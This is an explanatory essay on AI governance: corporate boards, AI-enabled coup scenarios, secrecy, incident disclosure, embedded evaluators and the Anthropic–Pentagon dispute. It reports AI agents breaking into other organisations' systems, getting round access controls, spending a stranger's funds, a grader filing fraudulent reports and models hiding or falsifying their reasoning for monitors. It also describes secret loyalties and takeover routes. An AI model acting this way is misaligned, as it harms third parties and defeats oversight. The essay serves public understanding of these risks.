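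OpenAI tried a different arrangement, putting the company under the control of a nonprofit whose directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four votes were formally enough. But Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

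A law firm's review later found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous release. It did show that the employees also had to agree, even though they had no vote, because the company was worth little without them.

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead on the condition that directors put the company's mission before profit on questions of safety. A Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt releases.

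Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trust's power to choose directors was designed to grow in stages until it could elect a majority of the board.

| Body | What it can block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's board | Very little that Zuckerberg wants | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Any company decision, by replacing the company's directors | Almost the same people sit on both boards |
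| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model | Some accidents happen before release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's choice of strategy or chief executive, once its directors are a majority | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent |

The committee's power to halt a release is no help when the harm doesn't come from a release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Anthropic's trust can't halt a release directly. Its trustees would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them, and the directors would have to overrule the chief executive. That could take weeks, but a company can put a model online in an afternoon.

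Day-to-day decisions need fewer people. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" both had to approve the release of a more dangerous model, and they had to inform the board and the trust first. Requiring two approvals is better than requiring one, but the officer, Jared Kaplan, had founded the company with the chief executive, and co-founders are likely to share many of the same mistakes.

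None of these bodies gives a vote to the people outside the company who would bear most of the loss. An American president at least answers to voters, though only in one country.

### When leaders no longer need anyone's help

Leaders have always depended on the cooperation of people whose consent the law doesn't require. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but the coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. OpenAI's employees had similar power over their board. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and engineers.

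*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. It considers both heads of state and the leaders of AI companies.

A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. The leader would need only a legal-looking reason to deploy them, and an army of them would then carry out orders that a human army would refuse.

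The leader of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that stayed hidden until the models were running government offices or weapons. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A few people at one company might therefore corrupt systems that many institutions depended on.

Finally, a small group could keep the strongest AI systems for itself. If those systems could do the work of thousands of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, the group might overpower a government that had only older models. The group could be a company's executives or officials who had taken control of the company's work.

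In each case the danger grows as the number of holders falls, because several holders with similar systems can detect and resist a takeover by one of them. The main drawback of merging AI projects to end a race or to escape the unilateralist's curse is that it can leave a sole holder with no rival to resist it.

Whether merging the holders reduces the overall danger depends on how independent their mistakes are. In the table of errors above, going from ten holders to one lowers the chance of a wrong step by 35 percentage points if the errors are independent, but by only 9 points if they are mostly shared. Suppose that concentrating the technology adds a 15% chance that someone uses it to seize power, and that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as the accident. The merger would then be worthwhile if errors are independent, but not if they are mostly shared. AI companies train similar models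 by similar methods and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so the case of mostly shared errors is probably closer to the truth.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend ways to restore the need for many people to agree before a coup can succeed. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the company's chief executive orders it. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and require it to obey the law rather than any one official. More than one institution should have access to the most powerful systems.

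An AI that refuses illegal orders might be more reliable than a launch crew, since nobody could threaten its family or end its career. But every copy of a model would make the same decision, so the agreement of a million copies would count as only one. Whoever trains the model could also train the refusal out of it, and would be best placed to hide the change.

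## Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A company or state that can hide what it does can escape most of the other restraints. Victims can't sue over a leak they don't know about, and voters can't punish a government for it. A company or state that can't check whether its rival has slowed down also has little reason to slow down. Even within an organization, requiring a second person's approval adds little if the first person decides what the second gets to read.

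Secrecy also affects what a holder does after an accident. Suppose that admitting the accident would cost it C in compensation, lost business or embarrassment. Hiding the accident costs nothing unless someone finds out, which has probability q and would cost K. A holder that cares only about its own costs will admit the accident if

qK > C.

If admitting a problem would cost the holder of a technology $10 million and exposure would cost it $50 million, the holder stays silent unless it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. Inspectors, journalists and whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, and penalties for concealment raise the cost of exposure. Officials who expect to retire before anyone finds out may treat that cost as close to zero.

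### Classification and trade secrets

States hide information by classifying it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if they had never worked for the government. An American official who leaks defence secrets can go to prison.

Companies rely on trade secret law and confidentiality agreements, so an employee who discloses confidential information mostly risks dismissal, financial loss and a lawsuit. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

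Courts can usually force companies, but not states, to reveal what they keep secret. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to give its internal files to the other side. A West Virginia farmer who sued the chemical company DuPont in 1999 obtained more than 100,000 pages this way, and they showed that DuPont had spent decades studying the dangers of a chemical found in the local water.

The US government can refuse such an order. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, declassified decades later, contained little about the equipment but described an engine fire and the lack of heat shields that the Air Force's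 own orders required. In 2005 an appeals court rejected the families' attempt to reopen the case because the Air Force might honestly have meant to protect details of the aircraft itself.

Keeping some information secret, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious, protects everyone. But people who are legitimately allowed to keep a dangerous design secret can usually hide their own mistakes with it too.

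### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax after spores escaped from a military microbiology plant there. At least 66 died. The government blamed meat from infected animals, which was believable because livestock get anthrax. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from their autopsies.

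In 1980 the United States publicly raised the possibility of a leak, and the Soviet government denied it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present it to American scientists. Outside experts could see only the evidence that the Soviet government chose to show them, which made the lie hard to detect.

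Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. He had run the Communist Party in the region at the time of the leak. Meselson's team arrived in the city the next month and traced where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill.

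Bad meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind. The autopsies also showed the worst damage in the chest, which meant the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak.

The false claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak helped hide a much larger, banned Soviet weapons programme. Much of that programme was concealed within Biopreparat, which supposedly made drugs and vaccines for civilians but employed scientists to work on anthrax, plague and other diseases. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people. According to Alibek, the leadership responded to the Sverdlovsk accident by moving anthrax production to a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, where the programme grew.

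Alibek's figures deserve some caution because he had left for the United States and was selling a book, but other evidence supports the main story. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British inspectors who visited several sites in 1991 saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts still denied everything. Russia has never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors.

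Soviet leaders had a strong reason to hide the 1979 leak, because admitting it would have revealed that they had broken a treaty. They also controlled the newspapers, courts and hospitals that might have exposed them.

### How outsiders find out what a state is doing

Legislatures can call witnesses and demand documents, and sometimes they find things the head of government does not know about. In February 1970 President Nixon ordered the destruction of US toxin weapons. Five years later a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept about 11 grams of a shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people. An official who thought it too valuable to destroy had put it in storage. The committee could investigate because the Senate does not answer to the president.

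Officials can also leak to the press, as Ellsberg did with the Pentagon Papers, but they may be severely punished for it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel has still not officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. American intelligence employees may take serious concerns to an inspector general or to certain committees of Congress, but the law does not protect them if they go to a journalist instead.

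These checks are slow. People who drank milk contaminated by the Nevada tests learned of the danger long after they could have done anything about it.

### What AI companies keep inside

Frontier AI companies use their models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise in this period, when a model could sabotage its successor or start running copies of itself without permission. Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the break-in happened much earlier in development.

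After that incident, OpenAI began to publish other cases. On 16 September it posted *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in ways their developers had not authorized. There were 19 reports by mid-October, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the incidents dated from May and June, and OpenAI took months to find them and make them public.

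In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website after finding a way around its access controls. The model's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second AI model grading the work did not consistently mark it down. In another case, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own.

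OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, since its framework is voluntary. But it decides which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many it has left out. The delays point to a different problem from the one at Sverdlovsk, where the people in charge knew what they were hiding. OpenAI could not have told anyone about most of these incidents when they happened because it had not noticed them.

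### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages.

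| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists |
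| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have been told |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach of Australian government websites and at least 29 more to report it. The government then took nine days to inform Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Albanese still called the incident "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

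Australia's parliament then questioned the company. According to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a committee on AI, where Anthropic also appeared. Parliament was also a check on the government. Ministers released almost 100 pages of messages because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to announce it themselves.

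### Fears about unreleased models

Employees can reveal things that a company's official reports leave out. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe the more powerful models can be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

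The sources are anonymous, and they disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. Outsiders cannot test the models the sources describe. But the companies did not deny the central claim. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Some people at AI companies want to keep the strongest future models for internal use and sell only products built with them. That would prevent some misuse, but outside researchers would lose their best chance to examine the models. Many disclosure rules also wouldn't cover these models, because the rules apply only when a company releases something.

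### What the law makes companies report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to issue a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't request these incident reports or summaries.

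The Medicare breach probably would not have counted as a critical incident. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt in Australia, and the agent tricked a foreign government's server rather than its developer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the law adds very little to K for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

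New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but was not due to take effect until 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. However, the Act applies to models on the European market, so it is less clear what a company must report about a model it never releases.

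California also bars developers from punishing safety employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection does not cover telling a journalist, so it would have done little for the people who spoke to Mills. But a private company can't imprison a whistleblower, as Israel imprisoned Vanunu.

Investors also have a right to information, at least in companies listed on a stock exchange, as Anthropic now is. American law requires such a company to disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. But investors care mainly about the value of their shares, and a small chance that the company's technology will kill millions of people may affect that value less than a lost contract would.

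### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. This could solve part of the secrecy problem, because independent evaluators would see confidential evidence without publishing details that might help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

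OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows it to request redactions and delays before they publish. The main public terms differ between evaluators:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can remove sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
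| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The fourth organization, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent check. He welcomes the programme but concludes it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the access much more restrictive than "employee level".

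Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* accepts this description. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps the public from learning about the models that worry employees. However, the full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

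METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason in a dangerous race, but a company protecting its profits would want the same redactions, so a reader can't tell the two motives apart.

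METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It could also disagree with the company publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

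Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and soon used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against users.

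Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and that METR acknowledges its staff's strong social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is correct, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can punish the bank. Evaluators make it more likely that someone outside learns of a danger, which raises q, but they can't penalize a company or order it to stop. Government testing before release could add the power to order a stop, if a legislature granted it.

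### Democracies and dictatorships

Two accidents at state-owned plutonium works in the autumn of 1957 allow an unusually close comparison. After a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym, the Soviet authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes over the next two years without telling them why. They did not admit the accident until 1989. Less than two weeks after the explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in Britain. The government announced the fire within days and destroyed milk from the surrounding farms. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it stayed secret for 30 years.

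Companies in democracies can hide information for a long time too. Tokyo Electric falsified safety inspection records at its nuclear plants starting in the 1980s. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected one of its reactors for an American contractor, reported the falsification to the Japanese government. Officials passed his name to the company, and the public heard nothing until 2002. The company's president then resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

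Private ownership does little to prevent secrecy where the state controls the press. In 2008 the Chinese dairy company Sanlu sold infant formula containing an industrial chemical. Six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. Sanlu had received complaints for months, and local officials kept quiet during the Beijing Olympics. The story came out after Sanlu's part-owner, a New Zealand company, told its own government, which told Beijing. Chinese leaders then punished the company severely, but they would have been much less likely to punish themselves.

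These few cases came to light, so they can't show how often concealment succeeds. They do suggest that the political system matters more than the type of owner when an accident harms people outside the plant. In a democracy, outsiders can usually investigate the owner, whether it is a ministry or a company. Ownership matters most in a dictatorship, because the state may expose a company's accidents but no independent body can expose its own.

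Democracies have less of an advantage when the work is classified. The CIA's poison and the report on the bomber crash stayed secret in a country with a free press and independent courts. If the US government took over Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest models and classified them, employees who told a reporter about their fears could face prosecution.

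## Disputes between governments and AI companies in 2026

The US government does not own any of the leading AI models, but in 2026 it twice tried to overrule Anthropic, which owns some of them. In February it demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. In June it ordered the company to cut off foreign users' access to its two strongest models. Between these disputes, Anthropic decided on its own who would get access to a model that was unusually good at hacking.

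### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of which neither side disputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

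The limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after handing it over. The Pentagon ran the model and decided how to use it from day to day. Anthropic's power was in deciding whether to sell, and on what terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight on its own, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not protect Americans very well.

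Both limits also make an AI-enabled coup harder, because autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders. Amodei made a similar point in a January essay and called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

### The ultimatum

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a legal label for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use, even though the second implied that the Pentagon could not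 do without it.

Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told everyone who does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his instruction would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Until then the government had given the label only to companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

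The penalty was much larger than the contract at stake. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company told the court that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if all the measures took effect. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's annual value. A company willing to lose a customer to keep a safeguard may not be willing to lose 20 times that customer's revenue.

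### Should a supplier set limits on an army?

Trump and Hegseth argued that the decision was not Anthropic's to make, because voters elect the commander-in-chief and did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, makes a more measured case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

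The Pentagon's best example came from a meeting in December 2025. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company for permission when they needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack would hardly have time to call and wait for an answer.

Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. But Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

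In a memo, Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The fear is reasonable, since a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, but it applies to every AI company. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so this risk could not explain why officials singled out Anthropic.

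Anthropic mainly answered that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth himself had said that many other vendors were available, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them.

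Thayer and Judge Lin both accept that elected leaders should decide how the country fights and that a company may decline to supply them. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that declines.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. Congress had assigned cases under the newer one to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one.

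| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
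| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. An American company that the Pentagon had cleared for top-secret work is hard to describe as an adversary, but "any person" who might "manipulate" a product is a much broader category. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority took the view that Anthropic fits this broader category because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once.

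The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He accepted that a safety rule with "noble intentions" could still make a weapon fail. The majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and ruining important operations, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

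Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model the Pentagon is already using, but the D.C. Circuit considered the next one. Katsas had pointed out at the May hearing that AI "three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon would therefore soon need a new version, which Anthropic would have trained. This is a fair point, but the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and could reject one that refused orders. A model would fail in battle only if the tests missed the problem, which they might if the model refused only in rare circumstances.

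Few actual refusals are documented. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which the ordinary commercial model the agency was using turned down some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Commercial safeguards against making biological weapons could easily get in the way of people who study dangerous diseases, which is a nuisance but far from sabotage.

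### Punishment or procurement?

The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. The reason matters because the Constitution forbids officials from punishing a company for its opinions, but they may stop buying from a supplier that rejects their terms.

Lin thought the evidence of punishment was overwhelming. The two limits had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk in that time. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after newspapers had reported the dispute. Michael complained in a memo that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials were also close to signing a contract with Anthropic, which they would not have been if they had really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we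 are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit majority gave a simpler explanation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the Pentagon excluded it only after it rejected a term officials considered essential.

Both explanations can be partly true, because the government took several kinds of measures. Removing Claude from military systems could at least protect those systems from a model that might refuse orders. Forbidding contractors to use Claude for unrelated work, or banning it from the federal housing regulator, could not protect them. Those wider measures look most like punishment, and Lin struck them down. The narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain remained in force under the 2018 law.

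Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected even to the narrower measure, which she had called "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. Bot Mutiny reports that she interpreted "manipulate" by the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to obey the defence secretary or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law pointed to different threats.

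Henderson's warning matters for safety beyond this contract. If the ruling stands, a company that adds a safeguard to a model for military use must consider whether officials will dislike it and how the label would harm the company. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google saw this danger and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse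 expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Officials do not all agree about the company. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

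Neither side got what it originally wanted. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without limits, while Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier with its limits in place. Anthropic kept its limits but no longer supplies Claude to the Pentagon.

Anthropic's refusal may not have restrained the armed forces much. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked internal memo, though he had an obvious reason to think badly of a rival's contract. Whatever the terms of that deal, a government that can choose among several companies can get whatever the most accommodating one will supply. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, with the suppliers in place of the twenty countries.

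### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, while it was suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, but it decided for itself who would get access.

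In this case Anthropic wanted restraint, and no government had asked for it. Mythos ran on computers Anthropic controlled, so the company could withhold access without a licence, a court order or another company's agreement.

The case for withholding the model is that defenders need to find weaknesses in widely used software before attackers do. Writing a fix takes time and installing it on every machine takes even longer, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, whereas if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone at once, criminals could have started looking for weaknesses on the same day as defenders.

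How much this was worth depends on how good Mythos was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn weaknesses into working attacks, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding weaknesses was less clear.

Epoch AI's review supports withholding Mythos from the public more strongly than it supports the hope that Glasswing would make software much safer, because an attacker has to exploit a weakness, whereas a defender mostly has to find it. The head start was also short, since other developers would have matched Mythos by about November 2026 if they kept to the trend. They had no obligation to choose their customers as carefully.

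A company making this choice is worrying for several reasons. A small hospital that Anthropic left out had nobody to appeal to, though it would still benefit if others fixed software it used. Anthropic also stood to gain, because calling a model too dangerous to sell helps advertise the next one. Exclusive access to such a model could also make a coup easier. Project Glasswing gave other organizations access, but Anthropic chose which ones.

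For about nine weeks, the company gave up selling a model of this class to the public and helped national security agencies at no charge.

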